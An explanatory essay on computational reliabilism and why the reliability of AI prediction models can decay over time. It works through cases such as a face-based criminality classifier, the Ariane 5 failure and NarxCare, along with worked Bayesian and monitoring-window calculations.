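# Why the reliability of an AI prediction process can decay over time

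## What makes an AI prediction process reliable?

An AI prediction model takes in data about a case and estimates something that nobody has yet confirmed, such as whether a patient is developing sepsis, whether an X-ray shows a fracture, or whether the voice on a recording is the suspect's. People who act on the estimate can rarely check it at the time, so they rely on indirect grounds for trusting it, chiefly the model's past record, the tests it has passed and its acceptance by specialists. Computational reliabilism is a philosophical theory of when such grounds are good enough. It is relevant to decay because it ties the justification of a prediction to facts that can change after the model goes into use.

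The older theory behind it is process reliabilism. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes his definition of reliability as a tendency "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". Eyesight in good light is a reliable process, unlike guessing. A pedestrian who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she knows nothing about the retina, as long as eyesight tends to be right in the circumstances where she relies on it.

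That feature makes the theory attractive for computing, where people often cannot inspect the inner steps. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations. They started from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. The machine may generate and discard the steps too fast for her to access them, or she may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time. Someone who understands a processor's circuitry can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do that for a large simulation or a large neural network. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing their results.

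One way to assess reliability is to examine how the model reached its prediction. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits a simple model around a single prediction and can show, for example, that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu while "no fatigue" counted against it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) doubts that such explanations are enough to establish reliability. He argues that it is circular to defend an output by pointing to the functions that computed it, because those functions are what we were unsure about trusting.

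Durán and Formanek looked outside the model instead. On their account, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it and she has reasons to think the process is reliable. Those reasons can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. They are evidence of reliability, which is a fact about the process whether or not anyone knows it. A process can therefore be unreliable despite such evidence, or reliable without it.

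Reliability also depends on what "the process" includes. Schmidt and Blatt object that the 2018 account attributes reliability to the computation alone, although a human being forms the belief. In their example, a robot's screen reads "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits is more cautious. Only one of them may be forming beliefs reliably, even though both see the same output. The point seems right, and Durán has since accepted a broader view of the process that includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm. "Prediction process" here means the model together with its data inputs, its users and the way they use its outputs for a given task. Its reliability is its tendency to give adequate outputs for that task in the conditions of use, and it comes in degrees.

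### Three types of evidence

Durán calls anything that counts as evidence of reliability a "reliability indicator", and uses a microscope as a comparison. People trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer knows how to use it, and a scientific community can judge what she claims to have seen. He sorts the indicators for algorithms into three types.

Technical performance covers how developers build, test and maintain a system, and how often it makes errors. For example, if a model forecasts how a patient's disease will progress, developers can compare the forecast with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. A close match raises confidence. Technical evidence can also count against a system, as it did with Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients radiation overdoses after inadequate testing missed critical bugs.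 Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no back-up mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm.

A system fits with domain science if it incorporates what the field already knows. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which early in the COVID-19 pandemic identified baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. The system used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which showed that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, as well as proteins involved in inflammation. Durán imagines a twin system that finds the same drug by searching data with no such knowledge built in. He argues that researchers would have weaker grounds for believing the twin's prediction until clinical trials or other background knowledge provided the missing support.

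The baricitinib case also illustrates social scrutiny, the testing of a result by people competent to challenge it. In 2020, Ennio Favalli and other clinicians warned that the drug could impair the interferon response, part of the body's defence against viruses, and so expose some patients to infections such as herpes. The danger was greatest for people with weak immune systems. Peter Richardson, who had led the BenevolentAI work, largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued. The dispute helped to establish which patients doctors could accept the system's suggestion for and how much evidence they needed, which good engineering and sound biology had not settled beforehand.

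No formula combines the three indicators. How much a good result on one of them should raise confidence depends on the task, the stakes and the place. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser, which had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. (Reporters later found that many of IBM's claims for the system were inflated, so the American success is an unreliable baseline.) Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

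### Labels, ranking and calibration

The public usually sees a model's technical performance as a single number. Different numbers measure different things, but all of them depend on labels. A label is the outcome recorded as true for a case, such as "malignant" or "readmitted within 30 days". A reference standard, which can be a definition, a measurement or an expert's judgement, determines which label a case gets. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label, so wrong labels make the accuracy figure wrong too.

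Many medical models return a probability rather than a yes or no, and for these models both discrimination and calibration matter. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20 per cent risk will have the event. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

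| Patients | Predicted risk | Patients who had the event | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 40 | 40% |
| 900 | 2% | 9 | 1% |

The AUC is about 0.88, which is usually considered good, but the model predicts 98 events and only 49 occur. A hospital that treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50 per cent would treat 100 people whose real risk is 40 per cent. Halving every prediction would fully correct the calibration. It would not change the AUC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

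Any such figure also applies to a particular population. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains why. Developers split their data, choose a model using one part and estimate its accuracy on the other, which they must not consult while choosing. If the test sample is large, the estimate is very probably close to the model's accuracy on future cases, provided that those cases come from the same distribution as the test data. Statistical theory offers no such guarantee if the distribution differs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is now used on. Grote and colleagues mention the mutations of the COVID-19 virus, after which many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A diagnostic model built on those symptoms would have become less accurate even though the model itself had not changed.

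### A high score with nothing behind it

Durán's main example against relying on performance alone is a classifier that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016) collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Of these, 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects, and the photographs of the rest came from the internet. Their best model, a neural network, classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95 per cent, but that figure is its AUC of 0.954, which means that the model scored a randomly chosen man from the criminal set higher than a randomly chosen man from the other set about 95 times in 100.

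To test their result, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised noise. They also added visible noise to the pictures to mask any trace of particular cameras, and accuracy was still about 77 per cent. By the ordinary technical standards of the time, this was a fairly careful study.

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) explain why the checks did not help. Every criminal photograph came from the police or a public security department, and every other photograph came from the web. Any systematic difference between the two sources would therefore match the labels exactly, and a neural network will use whatever difference it finds. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this problem, because it breaks their link to the source as well as their link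 to criminality. Wu and Zhang conceded in a later reply that they had been unable to control for the men's socioeconomic status, and guessed that performance would drop if they could.

A defender of accuracy could fairly reply that the test was bad and that a better one would have revealed a worse score, so the case is not a clean example of a truly accurate model that nobody should believe. Bowyer and colleagues raise a deeper objection that a better test would not resolve. They argue that there is no sensible way to label a face "criminal", so the model has nothing to be accurate about. One man could be photographed before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, during his sentence and after his release. Unless one believes that criminals are born, any choice of which photographs to label "criminal" implies that forming an intention, committing the act or hearing a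 verdict changes the face. Durán similarly objects that the categories had no connection with criminology, psychology or law. Wu and Zhang later called their use of court convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight".

Their reply contains one more useful piece of arithmetic. They took the chance of a positive result to be 89 per cent for a criminal and 7 per cent for anyone else, and the crime rate in China to be 0.36 per cent. The chance that a man who tests positive is a criminal is then

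0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 per cent. In the study's own collection, where 39 per cent of the photographs were of criminals, the same error rates would make roughly nine positives in ten correct. The classifier is identical in both calculations; only the population differs. Even with a legitimate target, then, a good test result would have said little about use on the street.

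### The decay thesis

If reliability is a tendency that holds in particular conditions, and the evidence for it depends on current knowledge, then neither is permanent. Durán argues that a reliable algorithm may err occasionally, but that persistent failures shift its tendency to give good outputs and make it unreliable. Durán also notes that the evidence can weaken, since older indicators "can lose their appeal as new ones come to light". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, likewise argue that accumulating errors can make a process unreliable, and that a once compelling indicator can lose its power to justify as new methods, standards or evidence emerge.

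These two kinds of loss correspond to the two layers of the theory. In one, the process gets worse. Durán elsewhere gives the example of face recognition during the pandemic, when a system that worked well on bare faces began to misidentify people in surgical masks. Its old test results still held for bare faces but did not cover masked ones. In the other, the process may be as good as before, but there is less reason to trust it. For example, a hospital might run a model for years because it did well on a benchmark that researchers have since found is easy to pass using irrelevant cues. The hospital therefore has less evidence of the model's reliability than it thought.

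How an error affects reliability depends on what reliability means. If it is the proportion of correct outputs so far, each new error lowers it. Durán prefers to treat it as a propensity to do well across an appropriate range of cases. On that reading, an error is evidence that reliability may be lower than people supposed, but does not itself lower it. A run of errors is stronger evidence. Ferrario and colleagues decline to choose between the two definitions. The choice affects how much an old track record should count and how to interpret a rare but serious error that barely changes the average.

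Durán expects most of the indicators he discusses to last, with adjustments, through technical and scientific change, and the thesis does not say that everything decays. Neither he nor Ferrario and colleagues give rates or thresholds. They establish that decay is possible and what form it would take, but how fast it happens is an empirical question.

### Trust, norms and circularity

Critics have asked whether computational reliabilism explains anything. In *Through the Sands of Time* (2023), Ferrario pointed out that it may be circular. Computational reliabilists said that predictions are trustworthy because a reliable process generates them, but they also described reliability as the tendency to generate trustworthy predictions. Without a separate definition of trustworthiness, each term depends on the other. Ferrario proposed treating trustworthiness as something that varies over a system's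 life, and asking whether users' degrees of confidence change accordingly.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán define a reliable process as one that usually gives "epistemically adequate" results, rather than "trustworthy" ones. For a prediction task, adequacy means mainly accuracy on the measure that the field considers relevant. When the stakes are high, it also includes proper handling of uncertainty, use within the intended scope and an acceptable balance between kinds of error. This definition avoids the circularity of defining reliability by trustworthiness, because a clinic can check each of these things without first deciding whether it trusts the model.

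It also makes computational reliabilism more dependent on the field, which Grote and colleagues criticize. Two of the theory's four original sources of reliability, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, assume that the field has settled norms about what counts as good evidence. Machine learning often unsettles those norms when a field adopts it. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's risk estimate. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose "what it means to provide", namely an understanding of how far such models deserve belief.

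The defenders reply that the arguing and checking are themselves evidence of reliability. Ferrario and colleagues include monitoring, incident reporting, audits and control of updates among the social indicators, along with practices that keep a system open to challenge. On this view, a field need not agree on everything if it has working ways to notice and correct failures. The baricitinib dispute suggests that this can work. But medicine is a favourable case, because it already had trials, journals and broad agreement on what counts as harm to a patient before BenevolentAI made its suggestion. Where a field cannot agree on what a correct output would be, it has no agreed errors to monitor, and the objection of Grote and colleagues still stands.

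## When do accumulated errors make a process unreliable?

Every prediction process that stays in use accumulates errors, but a growing total does not by itself make the process unreliable. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about 50 errors in its first thousand cases and about 500 in its first ten thousand, and its error rate is the same in both.

Accumulated errors could mean that the error rate has risen, say from 5 to 15 per cent, because something in the process or its surroundings has changed. They could also mean that the rate was about 15 per cent all along and an early test happened to underestimate it, in which case the process has not decayed. A hospital whose model has got worse should look for what changed, and may be able to restore the old performance. If the model was never as good as the hospital thought, there is nothing to restore, and the decisions that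 staff based on the model from the start may need to be reviewed.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a model got 95 of its first 100 predictions right. Its true long-run rate of correct predictions, p, is unknown, but a Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how plausible each value of p is given this record. Beta(a, b) gives each value a plausibility proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Here a is the number of correct predictions and b is the number of errors, so the starting point is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95 per cent.

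The updating rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If the true rate is p, the probability of a particular run of s correct predictions and f errors is p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the old distribution by this term adds the exponents, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+s, b+f). The table shows two possible outcomes for the next 200 predictions. Its last column gives the probability that the true rate is above 90 per cent, which a clinic might set as its minimum.

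| Record | Distribution | Estimate | 95% range | Probability that p exceeds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 correct | Beta(95, 5) | 95% | 90–98% | 97% |
| then 190 of 200 correct | Beta(285, 15) | 95% | 92–97% | over 99.9% |
| or 170 of 200 correct | Beta(265, 35) | 88% | 84–92% | 19% |

With 190 of the 200 new cases correct, the number of errors has tripled, from 5 to 15, but the case for relying on the model is stronger because the estimated accuracy is unchanged and less uncertain. The variance of a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m is m(1−m)/(a+b+1), so it falls as cases accumulate. Here the standard deviation drops from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3.

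With 170 correct, the estimate falls to about 88 per cent. Whether that makes the model unreliable depends on the threshold, and Schmidt and Blatt complain that computational reliabilism does not set one. The clinic that needs 90 per cent now has good reason to stop using the model, while a clinic that needs only 80 per cent can keep using it.

The calculation assumes that p never changes, that old cases count as much as new ones, and that one error does not make another more likely. If the rate was constant, 88 per cent is a sensible estimate of it. If the model got worse, 88 per cent is too low for the earlier period, when accuracy was about 95 per cent, and too high for now, when it is about 85 per cent. With a constant rate, a gap as wide as the one between 5 and 15 per cent errors would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. This suggests a real difference between the two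 batches, but not necessarily that the model deteriorated, since the developers may have tested it on a hundred unusually easy cases.

### Can errors change a propensity?

On the frequency view, reliability is the proportion of correct predictions, so each error lowers it. On the propensity view, which Durán prefers, reliability is the process's tendency to predict correctly, and an error is only evidence of how strong that tendency is. Similarly, rolling ten sixes in a row doesn't make a die loaded, but it is a good reason to think the die was loaded all along.

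The decay thesis is awkwardly worded. Durán writes in *Beyond Transparency* that if failures persist, the propensity "shifts, rendering the algorithm ultimately unreliable". Ferrario and colleagues write that "the accrual of these errors would affect the propensity of the process". Read literally, both sentences mean that the errors cause the change in propensity. This mistakenly applies the arithmetic of the frequency view to a disposition. An accumulation of errors does not by itself change a process's propensity, just as rolling a tenth six does not load the die.

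On a more charitable reading, persistent failures are evidence that something has changed or was wrong from the start. Other remarks by Ferrario and colleagues and by Durán support this reading. When a doctor and an AI together have repeatedly outperformed either alone, Ferrario and colleagues call that history "evidential rather than constitutive" of the pair's reliability. A bad record should have the same status. Durán says in a 2025 footnote that an algorithm's reliability is "so to speak, readjusted" in the light of its correct and incorrect outputs, which makes most sense as a remark about our assessment of it. On this reading, the thesis is true but more modest. Errors give people reason to lower their estimate of a process's reliability, by an amount that depends on how many errors they already expected.

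Accumulated errors may themselves make a prediction process unreliable in one situation, when they change how its users respond. The users are part of the process, and nurses who have sat through hundreds of false alarms may begin to dismiss the alerts. The past errors would then have made the whole process less reliable, even though the model had not changed. We would have to observe a given ward to know whether this happens there.

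### One disastrous error

The Beta calculation treats all errors alike. If a system has been right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases, one more error lowers its success rate from 99.90 to about 99.89 per cent, whether that error is a misfiled photograph or a wrongful arrest. Paul Humphreys, whose notion of epistemic opacity started much of this debate, objected to treating errors this way in a 2020 lecture, saying that an agent's rate of success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors that agent makes".

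Humphreys was concerned with what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors, which are egregiously wrong outputs too rare to shift the overall rate. He held that a single such error always disqualifies an algorithm as a basis for knowledge, however good its record. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies to this challenge. Durán notes that Humphreys gave no test for telling a serious error from an ordinary one, and assumes for simplicity that the relevant community will recognise a serious error when it occurs.

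The severity of an error could matter for two different reasons, and separating them would make the debate clearer. The first is that an error can suggest that whoever made it lacks understanding. A pupil who says that seven eights are 54 has slipped, but one who says "minus a million" probably does not understand multiplication. Humphreys seems to have this in mind when he says that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". The second is that an error can do harm, and even a very harmful error can come from an ordinary slip.

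Schmidt and Blatt propose a simpler remedy for harmful errors than Humphreys does: require a higher rate of true beliefs when more is at stake. In an example they borrow from the literature on knowledge, a driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, we may say that he knows the bank will be open. If it would be a disaster, we expect him to check the opening hours. Philosophers call this influence of practical stakes on knowledge "pragmatic encroachment". Some of them reject it, but even they can agree that a radiation map for bomb-disposal police needs a lower error rate than a film recommender. On this approach, the severity of possible errors sets the standard in advance, possibly with separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and no single error can make the process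 unreliable.

### Durán's defence

Durán thinks Humphreys has a point about what errors reveal. He proposes tracing a serious error back to whatever was wrong with the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable, and then dealing with that. He takes his classification of errors from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished faults in the program, faults in the method and changes in the environment. A program fault, such as a rounding error, bears on technical performance. A faulty method, which includes a badly implemented concept, bears on the fit with domain science. Environmental change can bear on technical performance or on social scrutiny, for instance when scientists revise their expectations about how test conditions differ from conditions of use.

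In each case, Durán argues, a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator holds only in limited circumstances, like the test results of a face recognition system that had never encountered faces in surgical masks. An incorrect indicator never supported the claim; his example is again the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's criminality classifier. His example of a missing indicator involves NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Nobody who assessed the system had checked whether it could distinguish patients' prescriptions from their pets'.

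Durán first sets aside random errors. A passing hardware fault or a chance collision between two parts of a program can make a sound algorithm produce a terrible output. He calls this "epistemic bad luck" and compares it to a student who understands the mathematics but guesses wrongly on one question. To rule out bad luck, one runs the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs independently, it is very probably systematic.

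Rerunning the same case separates glitches from reproducible errors, but finding out how far a reproducible error extends requires trying similar cases. Many trained models are deterministic in use, so the same input always gives the same output. If such a model confuses two particular faces, it will confuse them again on every rerun, and the error will count as systematic under this test. But the error may be confined to that one pair of photographs and well within the error rate that everyone had accepted.

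For systematic errors, Durán proposes three conditions. If an indicator is inadequate, people should suspend their assessment until the original conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. Eyesight that identifies barns well on a clear day deserves no such confidence in fog, and nobody concludes from a foggy morning that the observer has bad eyes. In the same way, a border agency could stop relying on its face recognition while travellers wear masks, then resume once the masks come off or once a new method handles covered faces. (Durán's wording wavers here. He says at one point that the agency should revoke its assessment, and shortly afterwards that it should suspend it.)

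If an indicator is incorrect, people have to revise it. Durán's "anti-defeat clause" lets a person keep an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would make her stop believing the output. For the criminality classifier, the better indicator would exclude facial traits and draw on social, psychological or economic theories of crime. Durán adds that the replacement must survive the same challenge, so that people don't replace one bad indicator with another. The clause is sensible, but this classifier works only from faces, so it cannot meet a standard that excludes them. Revising the indicator therefore amounts to revoking the claim that the classifier is reliable, which is what Humphreys wanted.

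Engineers may have no technical remedy for a missing indicator because they do not know what they have overlooked. Durán therefore gives extra weight to social scrutiny, which can override other indicators. A doctor who sees that NarxCare has flagged Kathryn should check her medical history, and if the relevant community confirms that the system is otherwise reliable, its judgement can override the case for revocation. Durán limits such checks to critical cases, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. This works if the doctor's check becomes a step in the process that catches the error, but less well if the community merely declares the score reliable, because experts can be wrong.

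### Face recognition in court

Durán's main illustration is a face recognition algorithm used to place suspects at crime scenes. It has a flawless history, and forensic experts testify that it meets Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. Durán presents the rule as requiring a reliable scientific basis and known error rates. Then the algorithm identifies the wrong person. In the past, other evidence such as DNA would often have caught the mistake. Durán worries about cases without DNA, where a court may treat the algorithm as a source of knowledge in its own right.

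Humphreys's rule seems too strict for this case. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a history of 1,000 identifications without an error rules out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000. Even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error in the next 10,000 identifications would be about 63 per cent. A court that withdrew its trust at the first error would eventually stop trusting every method that ever errs, including human witnesses and fingerprint examiners. Durán reasonably suspects that Humphreys expects more than any theory of justification can provide.

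But the error may show the court that the algorithm is unreliable for a particular kind of face, even if its average accuracy is high. Suppose the algorithm has been right about 10,000 uncovered faces and then misidentifies the first masked one. For a defendant filmed in a mask, that one error is the only relevant evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. Durán's advice to suspend is right in this case, provided that the suspension covers only masked faces. He reasons similarly about baricitinib, whose danger to patients with weak immune systems did not, in his view, discredit BenevolentAI's suggestion for everyone else.

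Narrowing a claim of reliability does not help the person already misidentified, and it happens only after someone has noticed what the failed case had in common with others. It also does not determine how high the standard in a criminal court should be, because that depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person, which cannot be worked out from the error rate.

### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket is Durán's example of a serious error in a system with an excellent record. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The system that measured its position and movement used software from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the computer shut down. Durán says the system had worked on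 all the Ariane 4 flights and in all the testing for Ariane 5, so judged by how often it failed, it was reliable and the explosion was statistically insignificant.

The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) does not support this, because it found that no test had checked how the unit would behave on Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the large simulations of the whole flight used a software stand-in for the unit. The Ariane 4 flights were no substitute, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory, whereas Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The unit therefore had no successes under the relevant conditions before its first real trial failed, so the failure was hardly a rare exception in a long run of good results.

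The example makes better sense on the propensity view. Before the launch, the software already had a strong tendency to work on Ariane 4 and a tendency to fail on Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The explosion on 4 June revealed how the software had always been disposed to behave in conditions it had never met, so nothing decayed that day. The explosion gave no reason to distrust the same software on Ariane 4, where the dangerous values could not occur, but Humphreys's rule that a serious error always disqualifies an algorithm would have ruled it out there too.

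Durán first classes the Ariane 5 accident as a program fault and then, in a footnote, as a case of an incorrect indicator. It fits better under his heading of inadequate indicators, since the Ariane 4 record was good evidence about Ariane 4 but not about Ariane 5. On that reading, his condition for suspending judgement is more useful than he claims, because it would have required the engineers to withhold judgement before the launch, as soon as the trajectory changed, without waiting for an error. They could then have run a ground test with simulated acceleration signals, which the Inquiry Board found would have exposed the fault.

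His treatment of bad luck is less convincing. In a footnote, he responds to a reviewer who used Ariane 5 to argue that one cannot always rerun an algorithm after a failure. But the rocket carried two identical units running the same software, and both failed for the same reason, the back-up first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. Investigators later reproduced the sequence in simulations. The designers had included a back-up because they expected random hardware faults, and they had programmed the computer to shut down after any error, assuming the other unit would take over. The Board criticised this "bias towards the mitigation of random failure". It also rejected the idea that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming it is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. Anyone who attributes a serious error to bad luck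 should have to meet a similar burden of proof.

Ariane 5's failure was also unusually easy to explain. Investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, read their memory and found the unprotected conversion in the code. Pearl was describing systems whose failures cannot be traced this way. When deep learning goes wrong, he wrote, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong", including whether the fault lies in the program, the method or the environment. Durán builds his defence on those three classes, but Pearl's point was that people often cannot tell which one is at fault. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists this "error-related opacity" among the theory's main problems. Ferrario and colleagues answer that monitoring, escalation and control of updates can make failures detectable and let people act on them. That is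 enough for suspending a system, which only requires knowing that something is wrong, but revising an indicator requires knowing which one failed.

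## How much of an old track record should count today?

The Beta calculation in the previous section gave old predictions the same weight as new ones, which is misleading if the process has changed. Anyone who cites a track record therefore has to choose which period it covers, and that choice can determine whether the process counts as reliable.

Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls this the temporality problem. His example is storm forecasting, which became more accurate with better instruments and may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Until reliabilists say which forecasts count, their theory gives no answer to whether storm forecasting is reliable now, or was fifty years ago. (The similarly named "temporal generality problem" of Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, is about overlapping processes of different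 lengths that end in the same belief.)

### Five ways to choose the period

Frise found almost no proposals to assess, so he constructed five. To compare them, suppose a hospital requires 90 per cent accuracy from a model that makes the same number of predictions every month. The model is right 95 per cent of the time for 36 months and 80 per cent for the next 36, and then the hospital retires it.

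| Account | When a process is reliable | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | Its running success rate is high enough from its first output onwards, for ever | Never reliable, because the running rate drops below 90% after month 54 |
| Opportune | Its success rate up to one special date is high enough | Always reliable if the date is month 36, never if it is month 72 |
| Period | Its success rate between two fixed dates is high enough | Always reliable if the period is months 1–36, never if it is months 37–72 |
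| Historical | At any given time, its success rate so far is high enough | Reliable up to month 54, unreliable afterwards |
| Proximate | At any given time, its success rate around that time is high enough | Reliable for about three years, then unreliable |

On the Enduring, Opportune and Period accounts, a process is either always reliable or never reliable, so decay is impossible by definition. If the special date is month 72, the model was already unreliable on its first day because of errors it would make years later. The decay thesis therefore requires something like the Historical or the Proximate account. Enduring Reliability is also harsh on new processes. With a 90 per cent threshold, a single error in the first nine outputs permanently disqualifies a process, since eight out of nine is only 89 per cent.

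Frise raises three general objections to the accounts rather than refuting them one by one. The first is what he calls the unnatural deduction problem. We are confident that perception justifies beliefs and that guessing does not. If reliabilism is true, perception must have a good success rate over the relevant period and guessing a bad one. But suppose most people will one day live in machines that simulate a pleasant false reality, making most perceptual beliefs false. Or suppose our distant ancestors guessed constantly, and unconscious sensory information made most of their guesses right. If the relevant period includes the distant past or future, a reliabilist could deduce without any investigation that such things never happen, which is an absurd way to learn about the past or future.

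The Enduring, Opportune and Historical accounts all include the whole past, and the Enduring account also includes the whole future. A Period account could exclude the distant past and future by counting only a short period around the present, but Frise calls that choice "arbitrary, chauvinistic". Similarly, on the Proximate account, if guessing never justifies a belief, there can never have been a time when guesses were mostly right.

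This objection is much weaker against judging an AI model by its record. It works because we are sure about perception before we consult any statistics, and nobody is sure about a sepsis model in that way. A hospital that calls its model reliable has inferred this from the record, so it cannot then use the claim to deduce what the record contains.

Frise's other two objections concern processes close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent and a model has been right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If its next prediction is correct, its rate rises to 90.01 per cent; if not, it falls to 89.91 per cent. One output determines whether all the model's outputs are justified, including that output, which would be justified because it happened to be true. Frise calls this the difference-maker problem. The instability problem arises on any account that lets reliability change. In his example,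 Maria watches a sunset and keeps forming the belief that the sun is still setting. If the reliability of her process keeps crossing the threshold, her belief is justified at one moment and unjustified at the next, because of errors elsewhere that she has never heard of.

Frise argues that making the threshold vague does not help, because a single output can still stop a process from being clearly reliable. Treating reliability as a matter of degree helps more. One error in about a thousand cases then lowers reliability by only a tenth of a percentage point. A clinic that requires a fixed minimum should not switch a model off, or back on, because it crossed that minimum by so little. The sampling error on 1,000 cases is about one percentage point, ten times the effect of that single error.

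Tolly (2019), in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, replies that reliabilists can adopt principled and reasonable temporal parameters for which times count toward a process's reliability. Tolly argues that these parameters defeat every reading of Frise's argument that relies only on plausible premises, and that the remaining readings need premises that are unmotivated or that reopen older disputes about reliabilism. Tolly concludes that the passage of time gives no new reason to reject the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) says that reliabilists have generally paid little attention to the problem, with Tolly as the exception, and suggests finding out whether ordinary people agree about which times matter.

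Even if Tolly is right, a hospital still has to choose which period of the track record to count. Treating reliability as a propensity, as Durán does, instead of a frequency doesn't remove that choice. Frise makes the same point about versions of reliabilism that treat past performance as only a guide to reliability, where someone still has to decide which past outputs are a useful guide.

### Predictions made before the decay

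A process can also decay after it has produced a belief that people still hold. Frise imagines a man named Jones who forms a belief at noon through a reliable process that becomes unreliable at midnight. The belief might lose its justification at midnight or keep it. Frise assumes the belief loses its justification, but only for the sake of argument, since he thinks reliabilism fares no better on the alternatives.

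It seems more sensible to judge a stored prediction by how reliable the process was when it made the prediction. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner in June and its model starts to misread the new images. The model's readings from March are no worse for this, because they were based on images from the old scanner. A five-year risk estimate made in March is less secure than those readings, because a change in treatment or in the disease could affect the years it covers.

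Later evidence can also weaken the hospital's justification for trusting old readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who sees a red vase in good light and then hears from a friend that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her belief seems to lose its justification even if the friend is mistaken. Similarly, if the hospital discovers in September that its model is failing but doesn't know when the failures began, it has reason to doubt the March readings until it can date the change.

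### Long and short windows

How soon a hospital discovers the change depends partly on how it averages the record. In the example above, accuracy drops from 95 to 80 per cent and the threshold is 90. An average falls below 90 once more than a third of its cases come from the bad period, because (95 − 90) / (95 − 80) = 1/3. After 36 good months and k bad ones, the bad share of the whole record is k/(36 + k), which reaches a third when k is 18. The all-time average therefore doesn't drop below 90 per cent until the nineteenth bad month. If the good period had lasted ten years instead of three, it would have stayed at or above 90 for the first five years of poor performance.

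A three-month average reacts far sooner. It falls to 90 per cent after one bad month, (95 + 95 + 80)/3, and to 85 per cent after two.

The drawback of a short window is noise. Suppose the model makes 20 predictions a month. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model whose true accuracy is still 95 per cent scores below 90 per cent by bad luck.

| Average over | Cases | Month of the decline in which the expected average drops below 90% | Chance of a false alarm at any one check |
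|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 1st | 7.5% |
| 3 months | 60 | 2nd | 3% |
| 12 months | 240 | 5th | 0.05% |
| Whole record | 720 at month 36 | 19th | under 0.0001% |

A hospital that checked a one-month average throughout the three good years would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It would also sometimes miss a real decline, since a model whose accuracy had fallen to 80 per cent would still score 90 or more in about one month in five. The all-time average almost never raises a false alarm, but by the end of the eighteenth bad month the hospital would have received 360 predictions from the degraded model, about 72 of them wrong, compared with about 18 at the old accuracy.

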